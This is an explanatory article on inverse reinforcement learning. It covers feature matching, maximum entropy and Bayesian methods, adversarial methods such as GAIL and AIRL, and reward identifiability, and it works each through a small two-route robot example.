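# Learning reward functions from demonstrations: inverse reinforcement learning, symbolic reward machines and safety constraints

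## Rewards, policies and demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from the recorded behaviour of an expert, who may be a person, an animal or another program. A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, so that the agent pursues a goal by collecting as much reward as possible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well under it. IRL instead starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

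Russell (1998) posed the question in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), one application he had in mind was computational models of human and animal behaviour, where rewards are hard to specify by hand. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They described the set of all rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal, and derived three algorithms for picking one.

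Economists independently arrived at a very similar question. A labour economist who wants to infer workers' utility function from their choices between job offers has a record of the decisions but not of the rewards. Econometricians model such choices with dynamic discrete choice, which has been in the literature since the 1980s. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model coincides, under matching normalisations, with a widely used form of IRL in which the expert's choices are partly random.

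Engineers had a more practical motive. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane, distance from pedestrians and more, and a reward function for driving needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently but did not believe they could write those weights down. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Demonstrating the task is much easier than adjusting a reward this way.

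### The forward problem

The usual model of the expert's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP). In Abbeel and Ng's version it has six parts:

- S, a finite set of states;
- A, a set of actions;
- T(s' | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s';
- D, the probability distribution of the starting state;
- γ, a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives;
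- R(s), the reward for being in state s.

Some versions let the reward also depend on the action, R(s, a), or on both the action and the next state, R(s, a, s'). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The reward likewise doesn't depend on earlier steps, which makes it awkward to express a task such as "fetch the key, then open the door". Reward machines are designed to remove that restriction.

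Suppose a robot can take two routes to a goal. The shorter route crosses a wet cell, while the other is one step longer but stays on dry cells. Every move succeeds, the run ends at the goal, and γ = 0.9. The goal gives a reward g, the wet cell gives w (a negative number if water is bad for the robot), and the start and the dry cells give zero reward.

| Route | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | Return |
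|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | start | wet cell | goal | | 0.9w + 0.81g |
| Long | start | dry cell | dry cell | goal | 0.729g |

The sequence of states and actions from one run, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), is a trajectory. Its discounted return is the sum of the rewards along the way, each shrunk by one factor of γ for every step of delay:

return = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ)

The short route reaches the wet cell at t = 1 and the goal at t = 2, so its discounted return is 0.9w + 0.9²g. The long route reaches the goal at t = 3, so its discounted return is 0.9³g.

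A policy π is a rule for acting. It gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s, and a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. Only the start offers the robot a choice, so its policy comes down to a single number, the probability p of taking the short route. The value of a policy is the return it earns on average, over the randomness in the policy, in the starting state and in the environment:

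V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) | π]

For the robot, this value is p(0.9w + 0.81g) + (1 − p)(0.729g). An optimal policy is one with the highest possible value. Reinforcement learning solves the forward problem, which is to find such a policy. If g = 1 and w = 0, the short route has the higher value, 0.81 compared with 0.729, because the routes then differ only in delay. If w = −0.5 instead, the short route's value falls to −0.45 + 0.81 = 0.36, so the long route is better.

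### Linear rewards and feature expectations

A separate reward for every state soon becomes unmanageable. Most of the early work therefore describes each state by a short list of features f(s) = (f₁(s), …, fₖ(s)), such as "the car has just hit another car" or "the car is in the middle lane", and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = **w** · f(s) = w₁f₁(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s)

Bold **w** stands for the whole list of weights. The robot needs two features, one that equals 1 on the wet cell and one that equals 1 at the goal, and **w** = (w, g).

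The choice of features determines how restrictive the linearity assumption is. Abbeel and Ng point out that any reward is linear if each state-action pair has its own feature, but this requires as many weights as there are pairs. With fewer features, the true reward may contain a remainder that no choice of weights can express. Their method then falls short of the expert by an amount that grows at most in proportion to the largest value of the remainder.

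What the linear form buys is a clean split between what a policy does and what that is worth. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted amounts of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ) | π]

Because the weights are constants, they come out of the expectation, and the value of a policy becomes V(π) = **w** · μ(π). Always taking the short route has feature expectations (0.9, 0.81), and always taking the long route has (0, 0.729). A robot that tosses a fair coin at the start has the average of the two, (0.45, 0.7695). None of these numbers depends on w or g. They can come straight from demonstrations, which are simply trajectories that the expert produced: add up the discounted features along each one and average over the m demonstrations,

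μ̂ = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾)

where sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the state at time t in demonstration i.

### The inverse problem and its neighbours

Arora and Doshi define the inverse problem as determining the reward that best explains either an expert's policy or a set of demonstrated trajectories, given an MDP without its reward. In the robot example, the expert takes the long route, and the problem is to infer w and g. A reward can explain behaviour only through a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how what the expert wants relates to what the expert does. The simplest such model is that the expert acts optimally. Under this model, the long route is evidence that the wet cell carries a penalty, if the goal is worth reaching at all, though many pairs of w and g would fit equally well.

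*An Invitation to Imitation* treats "inverse optimal control" as the older name for inverse reinforcement learning, while Arora and Doshi reserve the term for learning a map from the expert's states to the expert's actions.

Behaviour cloning also learns that map directly. It treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action there as the correct output, then fits a policy to these pairs by supervised learning, without using a reward. From the robot's expert, it learns "at the start, go long". Abbeel and Ng mention a cruder, related method in which a robot arm loses reward for every deviation from a demonstrated path. This works when the task is to repeat the path, but it fails on a highway because the traffic differs every time.

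Apprenticeship learning has a different target: a policy that earns as much as the expert does, measured by the expert's own unknown reward. Matching the expert's feature expectations is enough for this. Suppose that the learned policy's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Then for every list of weights whose length is at most 1,

|**w** · μ(π) − **w** · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖**w**‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

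so the two policies earn nearly the same return, whichever of those weights is the true one. A robot that always goes long has exactly the expert's feature expectations, (0, 0.729), and therefore equals the expert under any w and g. Nobody has learned what w and g are. Abbeel and Ng are explicit about this: their guarantee covers performance, and their algorithm, which guesses rewards along the way, may never find the expert's.

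Abbeel and Ng compared apprenticeship learning, which learns through a reward, with three methods that copy the expert directly. They used a grid of 128 by 128 cells in which each move went astray 30% of the time. They divided the grid into 64 square regions, gave a few regions a positive reward, and used membership of each region as a feature. One copying method, "mimic the expert", repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had a record of one and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned the expert's typical action in each region. Apprenticeship learning came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than mimicry needed. The two region-based methods never reached that level, because a single typical action per region is too coarse to express the expert's policy.

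The reward has far fewer unknowns than the policy, which explains much of the gap. A full table of the expert's actions has 16,384 entries, one per cell, while the reward has 64. The experiment also favored the reward-based method, because the true reward was linear in exactly the features the algorithm received, and the algorithm could use an exact MDP solver without having to learn the transition probabilities from the demonstrations. The advantage would presumably shrink with poor features or an unknown environment.

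### What the reward itself is good for

Although matching the expert's performance does not require the true reward, one reason to look for it is that people can read it. In a driving simulator, one of Abbeel and Ng's team demonstrated five styles of driving for two minutes each. For a "nice" style that put avoiding collisions first, the learned weight on collisions was −0.0767, and the right lane, which the driver preferred, had the largest weight of the lanes. For a "nasty" style, in which the driver hit as many cars as possible, the weight on collisions was +0.2340. A reader can see from the positive weight that something is wrong, without watching the car drive. A cloned policy has no such summary and gives only the action it would take in each state.

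The fifth style shows that such a reading is not always reliable. The driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, and the learned weight on collisions was +0.0094. Taken literally, the weight means the driver slightly preferred collisions, but that preference was not part of the style. Abbeel and Ng found that the weights generally made intuitive sense, but they note that their theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of weights.

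The other reason is that a reward transfers to new conditions better than a policy does, an argument Arora and Doshi credit to Russell. A slight change in the environment, such as noisier action outcomes, can make a learned policy useless, and there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward still applies, so the learner can solve the forward problem again under the new conditions. If the new environment has extra states, the reward only has to be extended to cover them. In a well-known application that used a reward in roughly this way, researchers learned a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then optimised the resulting reward with reinforcement learning to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

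A learned reward must be more accurate for reuse in a changed environment than for imitating the expert in the original one. Let g = 1, and suppose that the expert's true weight on the wet cell is −0.5 but the learned weight is −0.2. On the original layout, the long, dry route earns 0.729, while the short route earns 0.36 under the true weight and 0.63 under the learned one. The long route is better under both weights, so the error does no harm. Now suppose that a new wall lengthens the dry route, so that it reaches the goal only at t = 6 and earns 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531. The dry route is still better under the true weight, but the short route is now better under the learned one, so the robot drives through the water.

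Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish between two uses of IRL in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When IRL is used for imitation, the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's real ones, as long as they help produce the right behaviour. But if the purpose is to understand what someone wants, the inferred reward has to capture their true intentions as faithfully as possible. Ramachandran and Amir likewise separate apprenticeship learning from cases such as preference elicitation, where learning the reward is itself a goal.

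The choice of purpose also determines how to score a result. Arora and Doshi use the difference in value between the learned and true policies, computing both values under the true reward, and call it the inverse learning error. When the expert is optimal, this is the learned policy's regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the return it gets. They prefer this measure to comparing the learned and true rewards number by number, which misleads because rewards with quite different numbers can have the same optimal policy. They also prefer it to counting the states in which the two policies agree, which misleads because one wrong action can ruin the task. For example, a robot that turns onto the short route differs from the expert in only one of five states, but that is the only state where it has a choice.

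Calculating the inverse learning error requires the true reward, so the error can be measured only in tests where the experimenter chose the reward. It also depends on the layout used to measure it. For the robot with the learned weight of −0.2, the error is zero on the original layout. After the wall goes up, the robot earns 0.36 where 0.531 was possible, an error of about 0.17 that no test on the original layout would have revealed.

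## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Most IRL algorithms run in a loop. They propose a reward, work out how an agent with that reward would behave, compare that behaviour with the demonstrations, and adjust the reward. They differ in how they model the expert and in what they return, which may be a single reward, a probability distribution over rewards, or only a policy. The example of the robot with two routes is small enough to run the main algorithms by hand.

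### Rewards that make the expert optimal

The earliest method needs no loop. Ng and Russell start with the case in which the learner knows the expert's entire policy and all the transition probabilities. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the expert's policy afterwards. The expert is optimal exactly when no single deviation pays:

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and every action a

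With the policy fixed, each Q-value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality. In a finite MDP the conditions take the form

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

where R lists the reward of every state, I is the identity matrix, and P_π and P_a hold the transition probabilities under the expert's policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the list of state values, so the inequality compares the expected value of the next state under the two choices.

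For the robot's expert, who always takes the long route, this leaves one inequality:

0.729g ≥ 0.9w + 0.81g, or 0.9w + 0.081g ≤ 0

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the conditions for any policy. To choose among the rewards that satisfy them, Ng and Russell maximise the gap in value between the expert's action and the next best one, summed over states, minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The gap favours rewards under which mistakes lose a lot of value, while the λ term favours rewards that are zero in most states. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces an example from their paper in which only one state has a nonzero reward. A cap on the size of each reward keeps the answer finite. The result is a linear programme, which standard solvers handle quickly.

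For the robot, the gap is −0.9w − 0.081g. With a cap of 1 and λ = 0.1, the best choice is w = −1 and g = 0, which penalises water and gives the goal no value. With λ = 0.05, the solution becomes w = −1 and g = −1, because the short route reaches the goal sooner and a penalty on the goal therefore also widens the gap. The long route is optimal under both solutions, but neither much resembles the reward of a robot trying to reach a goal.

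Ng and Russell's second algorithm replaces the table of rewards with a weighted sum of features, for state spaces too large to list. Their third works from a finite set of trajectories, so the learner doesn't need to know the whole policy. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm includes a similar step for inferring a reward.

### Matching the expert's feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is linear in the features. Their algorithm takes as input an MDP without its reward, the features, the expert's estimated feature expectations, a tolerance ε and a solver for the forward problem.

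1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations μ₀.
2. Find the weights **w**, of length at most 1, that give the expert the largest possible lead t over every policy found so far, so that **w** · μ(expert) ≥ **w** · μⱼ + t for all j.
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, solve the forward problem for the reward **w** · f(s), add the new policy's feature expectations to the list, and return to step 2.

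Step 2 computes a guess at the reward. Each policy is a point in feature space, and **w** gives the direction of the widest gap between the expert's point and all the others. The lead t is the width of that gap, or margin. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, solves the same problem to separate two groups of points. The limit on the length of **w** makes this a quadratic programme instead of a linear one. Abbeel and Ng also give a version that replaces step 2 with a projection onto a line, so it needs no quadratic programming solver. In their grid experiment the two versions converged at similar rates, with the projection version slightly faster.

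Suppose the robot's expert always takes the long route, with feature expectations (0, 0.729) for the wet cell and the goal, and the algorithm starts with a policy that always takes the short route, with (0.9, 0.81). The difference is (−0.9, −0.081), and its length, 0.904, is the margin. Dividing by the length gives **w** ≈ (−0.996, −0.090). Under these weights the short route earns about −0.969 and the long route about −0.065, so the solver returns the long route. Its feature expectations equal the expert's, so no weights can make the expert score higher, and the margin t falls to zero. The algorithm stops after solving one forward problem, and the reward it has learned gives the goal a slightly negative weight even though the policy matches the expert's.

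The goal's weight stays negative because the robot cannot avoid the goal. If the robot could also stay at the start forever, that policy would have feature expectations (0, 0). Under the weights above, it would earn 0, more than either route, so the solver would return it and the loop would continue. The next weights must then score the expert above both the short route and staying put. The largest margin they can achieve is 0.542, at **w** ≈ (−0.669, 0.743). The goal now has a positive weight, and the long route is optimal. An error in the reward is corrected only if it leads the learner to a policy that differs from the expert's.

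The algorithm returns every policy it found. The stopping rule guarantees that, for any true weights of length at most 1, at least one of these policies comes within ε of the expert's return. It doesn't identify which one, because that depends on the unknown true weights. A designer can inspect the policies and pick one, as Abbeel and Ng did after 30 iterations in their driving simulator. Alternatively, the learner can compute the mixture of policies whose feature expectations lie closest to the expert's, and draw one policy from it at the start of each run. With k features, the mixture needs at most k + 1 policies.

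Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a number of iterations of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

and that the final policy comes within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k / δ)

These are worst-case figures. For the robot, with k = 2, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the second formula gives about 175,000 demonstrations. In the driving simulator, one demonstration of 1,200 recorded steps was enough to reproduce each style, as far as Abbeel and Ng could judge by watching.

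### Maximum entropy and inconsistent experts

Real experts don't always do the same thing. Suppose the robot's expert takes the long route in nine demonstrations out of ten. The average feature counts are then (0.09, 0.7371), and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches them by mixing the two routes in the same proportion. But no reward explains these demonstrations well if we assume the expert is exactly optimal. An optimal agent uses both routes only when they have equal value, which requires 0.9w + 0.081g = 0, and equal values would explain the opposite proportion just as well. The demonstrations suggest a strong but not absolute preference for the long route, which the optimality assumption can't represent.

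Feature matching also leaves the behaviour itself open. With more than a few routes, many different distributions over trajectories have the same average features. Ziebart's group resolved this with a principle from statistical physics. In Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner picks, among all the distributions that match, the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as spread out as the match allows. When actions have certain outcomes, the solution is

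p(τ) = exp(**w** · f(τ)) / Z

where f(τ) is the discounted sum of features along trajectory τ, and Z is the sum of exp(**w** · f(τ)) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Better trajectories are exponentially more likely, and equally good ones are equally likely.

The learner fits the weights by maximising the probability of the demonstrations. The logarithm of p(τ) is **w** · f(τ) − log Z. Its first term has slope f(τ), and the slope of log Z is the average of f(τ) under the model, so the gradient is

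(average feature counts in the demonstrations) − (average feature counts under the model)

Each iteration finds the policy for the current weights, computes its feature counts, and raises the weight of any feature that has a higher count in the expert's behaviour than under the policy. The loop stops when the counts match. It outputs the weights and a policy that selects actions at random with the fitted probabilities.

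For the robot, the ratio of the two probabilities has to equal 9:

exp(0.729g − 0.9w − 0.81g) = 9, so 0.9w + 0.081g = −ln 9 ≈ −2.197

Every point on this line fits the data equally well, including g = 0 with w ≈ −2.44, g = 1 with w ≈ −2.53, and g = 10 with w ≈ −3.34. The learner's final weights therefore depend on its starting weights. At w = g = 0, the model takes each route half the time and its feature counts are (0.45, 0.7695), so the gradient is (−0.36, −0.0324). All later gradients point the same way, and the weights settle at the point on the line nearest the start, w ≈ −2.42 and g ≈ −0.22, which again makes the goal mildly bad.

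The maximum entropy model determines the scale of the weights, which exact optimality leaves open. If the expert is optimal, doubling both weights changes nothing. Under maximum entropy, doubling them squares the odds, from 9:1 to 81:1, so the size of the weights reflects how consistently the expert behaves. The scale can be inferred only because the model assumes a fixed amount of randomness. Otherwise, an error-prone expert with large stakes would look the same as a careful one with small stakes.

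When outcomes depend on chance, a direct extension of the formula multiplies exp(**w** · f(τ)) by the transition probabilities, and it has a strange consequence. Take a choice between a sure reward of 0 and a fair gamble on +4 or −4. The two branches of the gamble have a combined weight of ½e⁴ + ½e⁻⁴ ≈ 27.3, compared with 1 for the sure thing, so the model picks the gamble about 96% of the time. It treats the lucky outcome almost as if the agent could choose it. Kang accordingly separates this trajectory model from the one in which the agent weighs each action by what it can expect afterwards. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, is of the latter kind and rests on three equations:

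Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Under these equations, the gamble and the sure thing are equally likely to be chosen. This model coincides with the dynamic discrete choice model from economics, and most later work uses it.

The group that developed the maximum entropy approach soon used it to learn the route preferences of Pittsburgh taxi drivers from over 100,000 miles of GPS traces, with features such as road type and number of lanes.

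### A probability for every reward

A line of equally good solutions is a reason not to report a single point. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, instead returns a probability for every candidate reward. Its inputs are the demonstrations, the MDP without its reward, and a prior p(R), which states how plausible each reward was before anyone saw the data. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard likelihood:

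p(demonstrations | R) = Π exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ\*(s, a′))

The product runs over the recorded state-action pairs, and Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking a in s and acting optimally from then on. The number β describes how reliable the expert is. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows the expert approaches exact optimality. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

p(R | demonstrations) ∝ p(demonstrations | R) · p(R)

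Suppose the robot's goal is worth g = 1, β = 5, and w is 0, −0.5 or −1 with equal prior probability. The probability of choosing the long route is then 0.40, 0.86 or 0.98, respectively.

| Weight on the wet cell | Prior | After one long run | After nine long runs and one short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 18% | 0.3% |
| −0.5 | 33% | 38% | 72% |
| −1 | 33% | 44% | 28% |

A single run barely distinguishes between the candidates. Ten runs practically rule out harmless water, and the one short run is strong evidence against w = −1, under which the expert would almost never make that choice. If g were also unknown, the data would provide information only about the combination 0.9w + 0.081g. Along any line where that combination is constant, the posterior would have the same shape as the prior, no matter how many demonstrations the learner saw.

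The posterior is easy to calculate for three candidate rewards, but for a continuous range of rewards there is usually no formula for it. Ramachandran and Amir approximated it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of rewards. At each step the sampler proposes a small change to the current reward, solves the MDP to get the new Q\*-values, and multiplies the new reward's prior by its likelihood. It accepts the change if this product goes up, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old. After many steps, the share of time the walk spends near each reward approximates that reward's posterior probability. The drawback is that each proposal, including the rejected ones, requires solving a forward problem.

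Deciding how to use the resulting distribution is a separate problem. During learning, it can be used to choose the next demonstration. Bajgar and colleagues, for example, pick the starting state from which another demonstration should reduce the uncertainty most.

### Learning from a classifier

Linear rewards need good features, which someone has to supply. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced GAIL, a method for copying complex behaviour without them. GAIL works with a policy's occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. This amounts to feature expectations with a separate feature for every state-action pair. Ho and Ermon prove that maximum causal entropy IRL with no restriction on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning on the inferred reward, produces a policy whose occupancy measure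 equals the expert's. The rewards act as Lagrange multipliers, one for each state-action pair, and the usual loop adjusts them until the two occupancy measures match.

Exact equality is a bad target when data are scarce. Most state-action pairs in a large environment never occur in the demonstrations, and a learner that matched the record exactly would have to avoid all of them. GAIL instead minimises a smooth measure of the difference between the two occupancy measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and estimates it with a classifier. The classifier, or discriminator, D(s, a) is a neural network that outputs the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not from the expert. The objective is

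E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy. The discriminator is trained to raise this quantity and the policy to lower it. Each pass through the loop has three parts: run the current policy to collect trajectories, take one gradient step on the discriminator, and take one limited step on the policy with log D as its cost.

If the robot currently takes each route half the time and the expert takes the short route one time in ten, the best discriminator gives D = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83 for the short route and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.36 for the long one. The short route has the higher cost, so the policy shifts towards the long route. Once the policy matches the expert, D equals 0.5 everywhere and every action has the same cost. GAIL therefore outputs a policy, and its final discriminator is useless as a reward.

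Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. It nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. On the hardest task, making a humanoid walk, it equalled the expert with every dataset they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. Behaviour cloning did better than GAIL on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. Methods that match a fixed set of linear features produced policies for a four-legged "ant" that did worse than random actions, which suggests that these methods depend heavily on the features.

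Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) changes the discriminator so that a reward can come out of it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it the form

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

where f is a neural network and π is the learner's current policy, whose probabilities the algorithm already knows. Here D is high for the expert's actions, the reverse of GAIL's convention. The loop again alternates between the discriminator and the policy, which now receives the reward

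log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

The average of −log π over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy. The policy therefore maximises the return under f plus an entropy bonus, which is the forward problem of maximum causal entropy.

At the optimum the learner has matched the expert and D = ½ everywhere, which requires exp f = π, and so

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s)

where π_E is the expert's policy. For the expert who goes long nine times in ten, f is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105 for going long at the start and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.303 for going short. In every other state the robot has only one action, so f = ln 1 = 0. The difference between the two choices is ln 9, the same number that maximum entropy found. But f puts the whole penalty on the decision to go short and none on the water. If someone drained the wet cell, or moved the water to the other route, f would still send the robot the long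 way round. Kang makes the general point that the optimum contains the expert's choice probabilities and nothing more, and that economists had a way to extract the same information in 1993.

Fu and colleagues were aware of this and proposed a second version, in which f has two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = r̂(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term r̂, which depends only on the state, is meant to capture the reward, while h absorbs the value of what comes later. Whether the split is unique depends on conditions studied in the theory of reward ambiguity. In experiments, restricting r̂ to the state helped considerably when the agent's body changed. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated ant to run and then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl forward and scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward. The policy copied directly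 from GAIL scored −58.8 and didn't move forward. The restriction lowered the score on a different test, in which a simulated cheetah had to run with no change to its body or surroundings. The state-only version scored 891.9, about half of the 1,839.8 that AIRL reached when f could also depend on the action.

### The cost of the inner loop

In nearly all these methods, most of the computation goes into solving the forward problem inside the loop. Value iteration, the textbook solver, repeatedly updates the value of every state, and each sweep is guaranteed only to reduce the remaining error to γ times its previous size. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, where γ = 0.99, a thousandfold reduction takes up to 687 sweeps. If each solution started from scratch, thirty rounds of their algorithm would need about 20,000 sweeps, and a Bayesian sampler that tried 10,000 rewards would need nearly 7 million. In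 environments without a known model, every forward problem is a full run of reinforcement learning.

Adversarial methods alternate between one policy step and one reward update, rather than solving the reinforcement learning problem completely for each reward. This removes the nested loop, but the policy still has to learn from experience. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL used few demonstrations but about as much interaction with the environment as it took to train the expert from the true reward. They suggest reducing this interaction by starting from a cloned policy.

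Another way out is to search over Q-values instead of rewards. Getting from a reward to its optimal Q-values requires planning, but the reverse direction takes one line:

R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′)]

Bajgar and a partly different group used this in 2024 to avoid repeated planning in the Bayesian sampler, but the sampler still scaled poorly to large problems. QVIRL, a 2026 method by Bajgar and colleagues, also avoids sampling. A neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, along with how strongly the Q-values of different state-action pairs vary together. Training raises the probability of the expert's actions while keeping the implied distribution over rewards close to the prior. A 2021 method of this type kept only a single estimate of the Q-values and so understated the uncertainty.

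Bajgar and colleagues applied QVIRL to grids, a lunar lander, a highway simulator and two Atari games, and present it as the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. Its speed comes from treating the largest of several uncertain Q-values as if it followed a bell curve, which it doesn't, and from using an approximate formula for the expert's choice probabilities. The posterior is also trained only on states in the data. Because uncertainty matters most in states the expert never visited, Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding trajectories from other sources.

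Economists encountered the same nested loop in the 1980s, and some of their recent work also removes it. Kang describes a 2025 method he co-developed that fits Q-values by using gradient descent to reduce two errors at once. The first is how poorly the Q-values predict the expert's choices. The second is how far they are from satisfying the Bellman equation, which relates each Q-value to the reward and the values that follow. In the tradition this method builds on, one action's reward must be known in every state.

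Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that the log of the expert's policy, the same quantity that AIRL's discriminator converges to, can replace the reward when comparing policies in the original environment. For the robot, always going long beats always going short by ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 ≈ 2.197. This difference is correct for every pair of w and g on the maximum entropy line, so the comparison does not require knowing which pair is right. To get an actual reward, the analyst fixes its average in each state under some reference policy, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero, and solves one more equation of the kind used to evaluate a fixed policy. The method also provides confidence intervals, with errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√n for n trajectories. It assumes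 that the softmax model of choice is correct, that the discount factor is known, and that the expert takes every action with at least some minimum probability in every state, which would not hold for an expert who never goes short.

Demonstrations are often scarce, so it matters how quickly the error shrinks as more are collected. The usual measure is excess loss, which is how much worse the fitted reward explains the expert than the best available reward does. Earlier IRL theory gave a bound on this loss proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) improves the bound to 1/n for maximum causal entropy IRL with linear rewards, so a hundred times as many demonstrations cuts it by a factor of 100 instead of 10. The result holds even if no available reward fits the expert perfectly and the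 expert doesn't visit every state. The paper also shows that the min-max form of the problem, which seeks the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best policy, is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Fitting the expert's choices by maximum likelihood is equivalent when each action has only one possible outcome, but can be non-convex when outcomes are random.

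In the same analysis, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood is equivalent to min-max IRL in which the candidate rewards are the logarithms of the candidate policies. Any statistical advantage of IRL over cloning must therefore come from restricting the rewards, for example to functions of a few well-chosen features.

The squared error in the weights also falls as 1/n when each direction is weighted by how sharply the loss curves along it, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do. For the robot, the loss curves only in the direction (0.9, 0.081) and is flat along the line 0.9w + 0.081g = −ln 9. More demonstrations determine this line more precisely, but an estimate can still lie anywhere on it.

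## Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

The robot's line of equally good weights is one case of a general problem. Russell noted in 1998 that IRL is ill-posed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether the coefficients of a cost function could be recovered from optimal behaviour.

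A reward is identifiable if the expert's behaviour rules out every alternative to it. Usually, many rewards are consistent with the observed behaviour under a given behavioural model. The set of all such rewards is called the feasible reward set.

### Trivial rewards, shaped rewards and unvisited states

An optimal expert's behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero everywhere and with any positive multiple of the true reward. It is also consistent with a reward that gives 1 for the expert's own action in each state and 0 for any other action, but this reward only restates the policy.

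Fixing the scale and excluding constant rewards removes the simplest of these cases. Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is harder to remove. Choose a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, with Φ = 0 once the run has ended, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any trajectory, the added terms contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

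The sum telescopes because each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left, and the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. Shaping therefore changes the return of every trajectory from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies and the set of optimal policies stay the same.

In the robot example, we set g = 1 and w = −0.5, and the robot receives the reward for a cell when it leaves that cell. We assign a potential of 1 to the start, −0.5 to the wet cell and 0 to every other cell.

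| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| start → wet cell | 0 | −1.45 |
| start → dry cell | 0 | −1 |
| wet cell → goal | −0.5 | 0 |
| dry cell → next cell | 0 | 0 |
| goal → end | 1 | 1 |
| **Return of the short route** | 0.36 | −0.64 |
| **Return of the long route** | 0.729 | −0.271 |

Shaping lowers both returns by exactly 1, the potential of the start, so the long route's return is still higher by 0.369. But the shaped reward penalises the step into the wet cell rather than the wet cell itself, much like the reward that AIRL's first version converges to.

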